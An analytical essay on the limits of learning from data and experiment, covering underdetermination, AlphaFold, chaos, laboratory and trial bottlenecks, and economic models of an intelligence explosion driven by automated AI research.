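The argument rests on how much a reasoner could in theory learn from little data. One bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so $n$ bits can at best single out one possibility from $2^n$ equally likely ones. In Solomonoff's scheme, a law that takes a 1,000-bit program to express starts with a probability of roughly $2^{-1000}$. A thousand perfectly informative bits could make it a leading candidate, and an uncompressed webcam frame contains several million bits. But a bit is informative only if rival theories predict different values for it, and every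 serious theory of gravity predicts nearly the same pixels for an apple.

### What a falling apple leaves open

In a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued that a superintelligence could learn a good deal from three frames of a falling apple, including that the apple is a solid three-dimensional object and that it speeds up as it falls. But titotal expected later frames to add less, because the twenty-first is largely predictable from the first twenty.

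Nothing in the video shows that masses attract each other. If two apples fall side by side, they move in parallel, which looks like evidence against it. Each apple does pull on the other, but if they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force is only

$$F=\frac{Gm^2}{r^2}\approx 2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{newtons}.$$

A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. Newton's explanation of the fall requires an object outside the picture more than $10^{25}$ times as heavy as the apple. Other explanations require less. The camera could be in a rocket accelerating upwards, the ground could pull on everything, or objects might speed up unless something stops them.

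Philosophers call this situation underdetermination: the evidence fits several theories that disagree about other things. Bayes' rule shows why more thought doesn't resolve it. For two theories $T_1$ and $T_2$ and data $D$,

$$\frac{P(T_1\mid D)}{P(T_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)}\times\frac{P(D\mid T_1)}{P(D\mid T_2)}.$$

If both theories give the data the same probability, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A preference for simple theories can still favour one of them, but here it favours the wrong one. Each pair of theories below needs a different observation to tell the two apart.

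| Rival theories | How far they differ about the apple | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth attracts the apple, or the camera is in a rocket | Not visibly | In distant places, things fall in different directions, all towards the Earth's centre |
| All masses attract, or only the ground does | Not visibly | Henry Cavendish's experiment of 1798, in which large lead balls attracted small ones |
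| Gravity weakens with the square of distance, or with the cube | Less than one part in a million over a one-metre fall | The Moon, which is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre and accelerates 3,600 times less |
| Newton's theory or Einstein's | About one part in a billion | Mercury's orbit, and the bending of starlight near the Sun |

One part in a billion of an apple's five-centimetre fall is less than the width of an atom. Cavendish needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, and titotal points out that nobody does an experiment like that by accident. A cleverer observer could think of more rival theories and work out sooner which observation would distinguish between them, but someone would still have to make that observation.

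The two writers are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says only that the machine would have relativity on its list of theories, and a machine that works through every simple theory might list it before seeing any apple. titotal asks whether the machine would have good reason to believe it. Yudkowsky's own story supports titotal. In the story, two theories of the first picture survive for ten years, and one of them treats the picture as a grid of cells like those in the Game of Life. The second picture eliminates that theory, and the third forces a major revision of the other.

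titotal's post opens with a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and invites readers to try deducing relativity from them. It later turns out that both are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that confidently deduced either theory from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

### Answers already in the data

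Real AI systems can use every measurement that scientists have published, not just three frames of video. titotal agrees that an AI could derive the right laws from the same observations much faster than people did. A middle position between the two writers is that existing data already determine many answers that nobody has worked out.

AlphaFold is the best example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists had known for decades that the sequence of amino acids largely determines the shape, but they couldn't reliably calculate the shape from the sequence. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

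DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 known protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. To add a structure, researchers typically had to grow a crystal of the protein, scatter X-rays off it and work out the positions of the atoms, which could take months or years. AlphaFold also relied on laboratories for its databases of protein sequences from many species. The sequences help because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so places in the chain that change together are probably close to each other once the protein folds.

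AlphaFold therefore found an answer that was already in the data, and it has saved biologists a huge number of experiments. But it came after half a century of measurement, and the blind test of its predictions depended on structures that laboratories had only just solved. In principle, the laws of physics determine how a protein folds, so a machine with unlimited computing power might not have needed examples. For a machine with limited computing power, learning from experimental results was a shortcut. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, notes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AlphaFold did much better than decades of carefully designed physics modelling.

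Nobody knows how many other answers existing data contain. Amodei guesses that hundreds of major discoveries in biology are available to anyone better at making connections, and gives the gene-editing method CRISPR as an example. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

The history of CRISPR supports only part of this. In 2005, researchers searching databases reported that stretches of bacterial DNA matched the DNA of viruses, and a machine might well have noticed this sooner. But it took an experiment on infected bacteria, published in 2007, to show that these stretches gave immunity, and more laboratory work to show in 2012 that a CRISPR protein could cut DNA at a chosen place. Scientists missed a connection for some of the 25 years, but they also needed some of that time to discover facts that nobody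 could have looked up.

Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, however, describes a case where existing data haven't been enough. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe in the world, and its full DNA sequence has been public since 1997, yet hundreds of its genes have no known function and biologists can't predict what a combination of mutations will do to it. Either the data don't contain the answer or nobody has managed to extract it, and it is hard to tell which without trying. In particle physics, it seems more likely that the data don't contain the answer. Amodei says that particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little data to choose between them, and he doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

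### How far ahead anyone can predict

Even a complete theory and excellent data don't always give a useful prediction, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses this to argue that some tasks have a low performance ceiling for any mind, however intelligent. Weather is the standard example. According to the paper, simulations of the atmosphere are useful for about ten days, after which they do worse than a guess from local climate records.

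Suppose today's measurements have an error of $\delta_0$, and a forecast stops being useful when the error reaches $\Delta$. If the error after time $t$ is $\delta_0e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ measures how chaotic the system is, the forecast horizon is

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by $\log_2 1000$, or about ten, days. Measuring a million times more precisely extends it by about twenty. A machine could design better instruments and a better simulation, but it would still face these diminishing returns. It also couldn't reduce the initial error to zero, because quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know both a particle's position and its motion. Heninger and Johnson say that chaos can amplify atomic-scale uncertainty into visible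 differences surprisingly quickly.

A superintelligence might still predict averages. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. In some chaotic systems, even the averages shift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate, but they consider the question unsettled.

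Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. In an essay that Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. They believe that human forecasters are already close to the limit. Chaos theory can show that a limit exists, but testing whether people are near it requires a record of forecasts.

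Limits on prediction also constrain action less than it may seem. A pilot can correct course while flying through turbulence that nobody could have forecast. Engineers mostly avoid chaotic designs and choose parts that behave the same way every time. A machine that could predict only ten days ahead could still do a great deal if it could keep checking and adjusting, but checking requires contact with the world.

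### Waiting for cells, animals and patients

That contact takes time. A bacterium such as *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, so one cell can become a billion in about ten hours. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide, so the same growth takes about a month. Amodei adds that animal experiments can take months and human studies can take years, or decades if they look at long-term effects.

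Many experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones. If a project needs a chain of $d$ experiments, each of which has to wait for the last, and each takes time $\tau$, then it can't finish sooner than

$$T_{\min}=d\,\tau,$$

however many researchers there are and however fast they think. Eight successive rounds of mouse experiments at three months each take two years. A better theorist might get the answer in three rounds, or nine months, and a test on cells that takes a week might replace the mice. Both are real savings, but the theorist has to be right about which rounds to skip.

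The COVID-19 vaccines show that thinking can take up only a small part of a project's time. Drawing on years of earlier research, Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but regulators didn't approve the vaccine until December. Even an infinitely fast mind could have saved only a few days on the design. Amodei thinks regulators could arguably have approved such vaccines in about two months, but most of that saving would have come from organising the tests differently.

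He also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. To have a good chance of detecting a drug's effect, each half of a trial needs about

$$n\approx16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

patients, where $\delta$ is the average effect and $\sigma$ is the typical variation between patients. If the effect is a tenth of the variation, that means 1,600 patients in each half. If it is as large as the variation, 16 will do. Better reasoning could therefore shorten trials by finding better drugs. It would help much less with a rare side effect, which only shows up in a large group, or one that takes ten years to appear.

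Amodei proposes thinking about intelligence as economists think about labour or capital. The "marginal returns to intelligence" depend on what else is in short supply, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five factors that can limit these returns: the speed of the outside world, data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws, and the limits of physics. He expects these to hold AI back most at first, and less as it finds ways around them, for instance by developing cell models that make some animal experiments unnecessary.

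He guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Research would speed up tenfold in this way if researchers spent nine-tenths of their time thinking and one-tenth waiting for experiments, and AI made the thinking instant. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because too many things would have to work the first time. He is optimistic mainly because a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of biology's progress, and the same few people often make several of them. He takes this as a sign that skill matters more than lengthy searching. These people may also make more discoveries because early success brings them better laboratories and colleagues.

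Genewein and colleagues use a gloomier term, the "Embodied Bottleneck", for the possibility that new concepts will have to wait for physical tests. They think this could add a "physical, linear slowdown" to self-improvement that would otherwise accelerate. The two accounts mostly agree about the obstacles but differ over how much better methods will reduce the delay. Genewein and colleagues' conclusion also depends on the abstraction barrier being real, whereas Amodei's delays apply to any machine that does biology.

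### Two decades of learning to drive

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow learning is the self-driving car. In a process that resembles AlphaZero's self-play, better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data, which improves the software. AlphaZero needed hours to surpass people at chess, while this loop took more than two decades on the road. *Lab vs. Life* gives an example of a problem that developers could discover only by putting cars on the road. Waymo's self-driving cars crowded into a car park while they waited for passengers, and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

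*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides based on the essay, argues that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing. The slides separate tasks where computation limits people, as in chess, from tasks where knowledge limits them, as in medical research, and argue that most tasks aren't like chess. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two resulting delays. Developers have to wait for failures that the system can learn from, and people may not want to be experimented on. Narayanan and Kapoor think the second delay matters most for new knowledge about people and societies, since nobody should let an AI company rapidly scale up experiments on economic policy.

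Part of the delay comes from how rare deaths are. In the United States there is about one road death for every 80 million miles of driving. If a self-driving car had the same death rate, the chance of no deaths in $N$ million miles would be $e^{-N/80}$, which falls to 5 per cent at about 240 million miles. So even a car that never had a fatal crash would need to drive roughly that far to show, from deaths alone, that it was safer than human drivers. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take almost five years. Using more cars or counting minor crashes, which are much more common, would shorten this.

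The case is less convincing for learning to drive than for proving that one drives safely. A teenager can learn in dozens of hours, helped by what they already know about objects and people. The cars needed millions of miles because their software learned slowly, so part of those two decades was spent waiting for better AI. A system that could learn from less data might need far less time on the road to learn, though the public would still want something like the 240 million miles as proof of safety.

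In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Second Thoughts suggests that a system might develop general skills in a field where it can practise quickly, such as programming, and then need little feedback elsewhere. If so, the slow feedback loop would matter mainly for the last stage of each new application.

### Laboratories run by AI

Developers are also trying to speed up the experiments themselves. In a self-driving laboratory, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes it, software picks an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software updates its model before picking the next experiment. Many of these laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, which estimates the result of each possible experiment and how uncertain that estimate is, then picks one that looks promising or informative.

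The most direct way to need fewer experiments is to choose them well. A yes-or-no experiment is far more informative if it splits the remaining possibilities in half than if it tests only one of them, and 20 experiments that each halve the possibilities can pick one answer out of a million. SAMPLE, a system that designs and tests proteins, came fairly close to this ideal in 2024. Four copies each searched for enzymes that could survive higher temperatures, and all four found ones at least 12 °C more stable than their starting enzymes after testing less than 2 per cent of the possible designs.

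*Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, September 2026) describes SynAgent, a system in which language models run the equipment and keep a written account of why some experiments work. Given the task of growing thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material, SynAgent produced highly crystalline films in 18 experiments. It also found that crystals form abruptly above a certain temperature and grow best between 650 and 690 °C.

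A simple sweep from 300 to 800 °C in steps of 20 degrees would take 26 experiments, only eight more than the eighteen used here, and lithium cobalt oxide is a very well-studied material. SynAgent's written explanation is more interesting because it contains a claim about temperature that other laboratories can test. An ordinary optimiser produces only a good sample and a list of settings.

Running many experiments at once has saved more time. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that GPT-5 had used a robotic laboratory to look for cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. The robots tested more than 30,000 mixtures in a few rounds, and the cost of the protein fell by 40 per cent. At one mixture an hour, the same tests would have taken over three years. But GPT-5 could learn from the results only between rounds, so testing many mixtures at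 once would save much less time on a problem that needed hundreds of successive rounds.

Better measurement can shorten each round of experiments. A laboratory at North Carolina State University used to wait for each chemical reaction to settle before measuring it. In 2025 it reported a system that varies the ingredients continuously as they flow through a tube and takes a reading every half-second, which gave at least ten times as much data in the same time. The reactions went no faster, but the laboratory now collected data while they were under way. Asimov Press recommends this kind of improvement for biology, where it considers slow experiments and poor measuring tools the main physical obstacles.

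Simulation can replace some experiments, as AlphaFold's predictions do, but only where somebody has already checked the simulator against reality. A simulation contains only the physics that its makers put in, like titotal's computer-generated apple. Genewein and colleagues note that nobody can simulate a new organism precisely enough over long periods. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, used calculations to choose which new materials to make. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that it had made no new materials, because the automated analysis meant to verify the products had misidentified most of them and the rest were already known.

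People also still decide what these laboratories are looking for. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) lists systems that make quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals) and search for new alloys and other inorganic materials. One workflow it describes, BOARS, keeps a person involved because a target chosen in advance can turn out to be too rigid, and an unexpected result may be worth more than the one the laboratory was built to find.

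All of these successes come from experiments that take minutes or hours, so a laboratory can run dozens of rounds. A study of whether a drug slows ageing has a $\tau$ of years. Robots can't shorten that wait, and neither can running a thousand such studies at once. Amodei suggests looking for something measurable in the body that reliably shows how fast a person is ageing, so that a trial could end in months. Researchers would first have to test whether that measurement is reliable by following people long enough to see how they age.

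## Does automating AI research provide the shortcut?

Unlike clinical trials, AI research doesn't have to wait for results from patients, and a successful experiment makes the next AI system better, possibly at AI research as well. If machines did this work, each improvement could help them find the next one sooner.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for this shortcut in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good took for granted that the better machines would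 in turn design even better ones.

Good didn't specify how large the later improvements would be. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap with an assumption he named the proportionality thesis, which is the second premise here:

1. People will build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves.
2. Any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines.
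3. Each machine will use that ability to design a successor.
4. Therefore each machine will improve on the last by at least as large a percentage, and after enough generations the machines will be far more intelligent than people.

How far the machines improve depends heavily on the second premise. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a thousandfold in 73 generations. But if each gain is only nine-tenths as large as the one before (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), the machines never exceed about 2.7 times their starting intelligence.

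Chalmers supports the premise with the example of Turing, who he thinks was only slightly better at design than the average person, yet designed a computer when the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of the field, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that the proportion would hold over many generations. Thorstad also doubts that Turing's lead as a designer was small, and adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer.

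### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

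The best-known figures, from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, are for computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research by the end of the period as at the start. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

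That seems right, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research effort doubled only about four times. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the amount of chip research, that would have been far more than the next doubling required, and progress would have accelerated even though each step was harder than the last. But denser chips couldn't do chip research, so companies had to hire more people and build more laboratories. AI systems that do AI research would supply much of the extra effort themselves.

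Thorstad also objects that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, just as waiting for experiments limits the speed-up Amodei expects in biology. Chip research, for example, runs into physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom.

He also argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in chess and Go ratings. This point is weaker than it looks, because each extra 200 rating points roughly triples a player's odds of winning, so a steady rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the units, and intelligence has no agreed units.

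Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only slightly beyond what we know now. He disputes the claim that machines would rapidly get as far ahead of people as people are ahead of mice. So AI research could speed up for a few years and then slow down without proving him wrong.

### The returns to research

Economists avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by measuring efficiency instead. Let $A$ be the level of AI software, meaning how much work a fixed stock of computers can do, and let $C$ be all the research that anyone has done so far. The standard assumption is that

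$$A=C^{\,r},$$

where $r$ is the returns to research. Each time cumulative research doubles, software doubles $r$ times. For chips, by a similar measure, $r$ was about 5, though that research also used ever more equipment.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that the speed of research rises in proportion to $A$. Each doubling of software takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before, but the researchers are also twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

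$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the last. If $r$ is 1.2, each doubling takes 78 per cent more research but only 0.89 times as long. If $r$ is 0.7, it takes 1.35 times as long. The dividing line is $r=1$, where the harder problems and the faster researchers exactly balance.

Small differences in $r$ lead to large differences in the pace of progress over time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and $r$ is 1.2, progress is ten times faster after about three years. If $r$ is 0.7 instead, the tenth doubling alone takes more than five years.

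Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considered the case where improvements get harder in proportion to intelligence. Growth is then linear ($r=0.5$), and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the published estimates of $r$ and adds a new one. All the central values are above 0.5. The last column below shows the formula's result for each.

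| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of $r$ | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |

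Tadepalli's own estimate of $r$ is just above 1. The staff of leading AI developers has grown about 2.4-fold a year and the efficiency of AI models about 2.5-fold, so efficiency has doubled slightly more often than the research workforce.

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. That estimate measures research effort by counting the people who published papers in the field, which may miss people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. The chess figure comes from better data but is further from modern AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses the chess estimate and concludes that the evidence doesn't settle the question, but that developers should prepare for the possibility of accelerating growth.

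Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more confident. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They calculate that if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

In their calculation, each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last, partly because they assume that doubling the research workforce multiplies its output by about 2.6. Most models assume that doubling the workforce less than doubles output, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If output exactly doubled, the tenfold acceleration would take nearly two years. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced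 AI, gives about a 60 per cent chance that a software-driven explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

For any $r$ above 1, the formula implies infinite progress in a finite time, which nobody expects to happen. Chan and colleagues note that $r$ must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but they don't know how far away those limits are.

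### More researchers or better ones

The formula treats research as a single quantity of labour, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power can do on the tasks that AI can handle, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can handle. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, research is held up by the tasks that people still have to do. Improving only capability spreads the same AI workforce across more tasks, leaving less effort for each.

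How much the remaining tasks matter depends on whether extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks in unlimited amounts, and people concentrate on the other 10 per cent. If research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, it can go at most ten times faster. If one kind of work can replace another as easily as Tadepalli assumes as a baseline, the limit is more than 300 times. Nobody knows which limit is closer to the truth for AI research.

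Tadepalli estimates that capability is improving more than fast enough to sustain an explosion, although the uncertainty range includes rates that are too slow. It is less clear whether efficiency is improving fast enough. An explosion happened in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, and efficiency was weaker than capability in 80 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent isn't a probability, because it reflects input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and learning the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

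### The need for computing power

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do what a human researcher does in a day, so this would be enough for about 20 million AI researchers, if expert-level systems take no more computing power to run than today's. But each would have only a tiny fraction of the computing power that a human researcher now has for experiments.

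Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They show that an intelligence explosion is possible only if thinking can readily substitute for computing power. Their estimates of how readily it can do so range from hardly at all to quite easily.

The answer depends largely on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but also make larger training runs possible, and the experiments then have to grow to match. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small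 models, and that better theory might let them extrapolate more. But the transformer improved large models much more than small ones, so a researcher who could run only small tests might have underrated it.

Past progress also depended on growing hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate recent yearly growth factors of about 1.5 from better chips, 2.5 from higher spending on them and 3 from better algorithms, which multiply to roughly 11. With hardware fixed, only the factor of 3 remains, which is less than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The estimates of $r$ may be too high because they come from a period when computing power and software grew together.

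Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that algorithmic progress might have been half as fast with constant computing power. This would halve $r$ and bring all the table's central estimates below 1. Even the highest would fall from 1.89 to 0.95, and progress would gradually slow down. This is the strongest objection to a software explosion, because it could reverse the result without any new obstacle. Estimates of $r$ also have errors in the other direction. For example, most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining.

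Ord adds that the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor, limits how fast capability can grow. A large training run can currently take three months or more. If each generation takes three months and doubles capability, capability grows 16-fold a year, which is a very fast but steady rate. Growth could still accelerate if each generation brought a bigger improvement than the last, but Ord shows that capability can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Developers can shorten the generation time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient training would also help, but nobody knows how short it can get.

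### Running out of human examples

The Forethought essay focuses mainly on data. It argues that better software can achieve the same ability with less data, so an intelligence explosion driven by software doesn't need a growing supply. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments. The harder problems are the quality of the data and whether it covers new ideas.

Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best training material that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Developers have so far moved their data closer to this ceiling by filtering out bad text, paying specialists to demonstrate their work and asking AI systems to reproduce complicated software that people wrote. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. These methods all extract skill that already exists. To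 exceed the ceiling, an AI system has to make better examples than any it has seen, by thinking for longer or by practising on problems with checkable answers. Forethought thinks this is possible but slower.

The second problem is the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about transformers from the original paper and from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that use the idea in different ways. When an AI system invents a replacement for the transformer, none of this material will exist for the new design. The system could therefore match human researchers at using existing techniques but fall behind them at using the ones it invents. It could write the missing tutorials and programs itself, but that takes computing power, and models often learn less from AI-written material than from human writing.

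Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same amount. The formula confirms this if the premise is true. Suppose $r$ is 1.2 and the first three doublings would have taken 6, 5.3 and 4.8 months. A constant delay of 50 per cent makes them 9, 8 and 7.1 months, and each still takes 0.89 times as long as the last. But if the length of the delayed steps grows by an extra 20 per cent at each stage, the ratio becomes

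$$0.89\times1.2\approx1.07,$$

and each doubling takes longer than the one before. At this value of $r$, an extra 12 per cent per stage is enough to cancel the acceleration. With $r$ at 1.89, it would take about 39 per cent.

The handicap might well shrink once AI systems can learn a new technique from a few examples, as people can, because they will no longer need a large body of writing about it. Forethought expects the paradigm tax to disappear at that point. But the handicap might also grow. Human experts can help build training tasks and check answers early on, and will be less able to later. A checker that occasionally accepts wrong answers also does more damage as problems get harder. No system has been through enough stages to show which effect is larger.

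Another difficulty, which Forethought partly acknowledges, is that much of the measured progress in software may have come from better data. If those gains came from copying human skill and can't continue, each doubling of research will bring fewer doublings of software, which would lower $r$ and not just add a constant delay. Forethought replies that data in many areas is already close to the human-quality ceiling, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. Overall, it judges that data problems are unlikely to make the explosion take more than twice as long.

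Forethought expects AI to learn most other jobs quickly once it has automated AI research. AlphaZero's learning method can master both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Human learning evolved for hunting but also works for string theory. An efficient learning method developed on digital tasks might likewise transfer to the rest of the economy. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI systems would have over 300 years of experience per job to learn from. Companies might refuse to share such records with an AI developer that could then sell the same skills to their competitors.

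### Skills that nobody has written down

Processing data adds no information about the world, and Benthall concludes that an AI system can't improve its predictions very far by modifying itself without new data from outside. But for AI research, the computers the system runs on are a large part of the relevant outside world, and each experiment produces new data about which learning methods work.

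Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, thinks that a lack of data will still slow the process considerably. According to Transformer, he sees AI research as many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects, running huge computer clusters and having good "taste" in research problems. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people haven't written it down. Some of it depends on studies that nobody has done, so even a system that learns efficiently from data would lack some of the data it needs.

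Reed gives the example of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, where he thinks it would take months to collect enough data even if every employee wore a camera, described what they were doing and answered an AI system's questions. The first attempt to learn from this new kind of data would fail, and developers would then need more time to work out how to use it. Many small delays like this could stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years. Reed also suspects that automated researchers will be worst at inventing new paradigms.

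Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replies that much more efficient learning is possible, because teenagers learn to drive with far less practice than Waymo's cars. AI developers already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects that "the market economy will find a way" around any shortage. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds practice environments for AI models, is less sure that money is enough. His company needs experts in attacking AI systems to design its tasks, and only a limited number are available to hire.

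The TSMC example is a problem for automating chip production, but a software explosion could start without automated chip production. Research taste is a better example, because software research needs it. Human researchers develop it over years of seeing which of their ideas work. An AI system could do the same, and its copies could share what they learn. But the most useful feedback comes from large experiments that take weeks and use a lot of computing power, so much of Reed's objection is another form of the compute bottleneck.

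### Measured speed-ups so far

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had made one important operation in training Gemini models 23 per cent faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. An AI system had helped to build a better one, but the gain was small because that operation was only one part of training.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, the evaluation organisation METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The trial covered 16 programmers working on software they knew well, and AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the result is still a good reason to distrust researchers' impressions of their own speed.

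AI use inside the leading companies has since grown very quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

These figures don't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26 per cent took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with much of the other work, or lower, if people spend time checking and correcting what AI produced.

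OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, measured by how long they ran. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since records began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. Attendance fell at the office hours some teams held to help researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them.

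People still made most of the important decisions. High-level planning accounted for a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI believes the agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the individual measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck.

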